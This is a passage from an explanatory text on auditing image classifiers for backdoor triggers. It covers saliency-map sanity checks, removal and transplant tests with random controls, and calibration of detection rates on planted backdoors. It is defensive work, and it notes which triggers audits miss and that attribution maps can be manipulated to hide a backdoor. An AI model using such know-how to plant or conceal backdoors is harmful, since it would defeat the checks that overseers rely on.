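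An auditor can also compare the map with one from the same network with random weights, which doesn't require a clean network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back. Raw gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps hardly did, so they cannot reveal much about what a network has learned. Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, even though the signed scores no longer correlated with the originals. If the yellow square on the harvester photograph stands out just as clearly with random weights, its contrast may explain the highlight, and the auditor needs other evidence that the trained network uses the square.

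### Removing and transplanting the highlighted region

The auditor can test a suspicious region by changing the image, whichever summary produced it. In a removal test, the auditor fills the region with texture from its surroundings and checks whether the label "tench" disappears. In a transplant test, the auditor pastes the region into clean photographs and counts how many the model then labels "tench".

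A region that passes both tests is probably a trigger, but it could be a real fish. A person can usually tell these apart by looking, unless the trigger resembles part of the object. If removing the region changes the label but transplanting it does nothing, the region may work only with a second patch or in a particular setting, like the star that worked only on wallets. If transplanting works but removal doesn't, the image may contain a second trigger, or the auditor may have left enough of the first one for it to still work. A region that fails both tests is probably the wrong place, though the result would be the same if the trigger were a filter over the whole image.

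Both tests need a control, because removing any large region can change a label. The auditor should repeat them with random regions of the same size and shape from the same photograph. If the highlighted region changes the label and none of 99 random regions does, the chance of that result would be at most 1 in 100 if the highlighted region had been chosen at random too. Random regions often contain plain background, so some controls should have as much contrast as the highlighted region.

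In a 224-by-224-pixel map whose scores follow a bell curve, MISA's rule of two standard deviations would select about 1,100 pixels, far more than the nine in a 3-by-3 sticker. The auditor can gradually shrink the selected region until the effect disappears, which gives a better idea of the trigger's outline than the map does.

How the auditor pastes the region also affects the result. Kiourti and colleagues show a road sign on which STRIP failed because blending the trigger with a white background washed it out. Completely replacing the pixels avoids this problem.

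### Calibrating the audit on planted backdoors

An empty map means little unless the auditor knows which backdoors the chosen settings would miss. To find out, the auditor can plant backdoors in networks similar to the suspect one, run the same audit on them and record the detection rate for each kind of trigger. The planted triggers should vary in size, position, visibility and poisoning rate, including rates as low as one image in 3,000.

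They should also vary in how sharply the network responds. The next table shows three versions of the toy ramp, each rising by 10, with a noise level of 0.15.

| Width of the ramp | Raw gradient | Mean, unlimited copies | Standard deviation, unlimited copies | Chance that 50 copies all miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 26 | 44 | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 1000 | 27 | 161 | 26% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 27 | 515 | 88% |

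An auditor who calibrated only on the widest ramp would conclude that 50 copies are enough, but 50 copies would usually miss the narrowest ramp. Nobody can set the width directly in a trained network, but adding different levels of noise to triggered images shows how quickly each planted backdoor stops working as the noise increases.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an image contains a trigger, and the pixel-map version of MISA raises no alarm. Based on MISA's results, the chance falls to about 0.7 per cent if the only possible trigger is a 3-by-3 patch. If the only possible trigger is an Instagram-style filter, the chance stays at 10 per cent, because the pixel-map version almost never detects one.

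Small calibration sets leave a lot of uncertainty about the detection rate. An audit that finds all 20 planted backdoors of one kind could still have a true detection rate as low as 86 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The rate also applies only to backdoors like the planted ones. Sarpong and Commey note that manipulation can produce arbitrary attribution maps while barely changing the predictions. Whoever trains the model is well placed to do this, so a clean map is weak evidence of safety.
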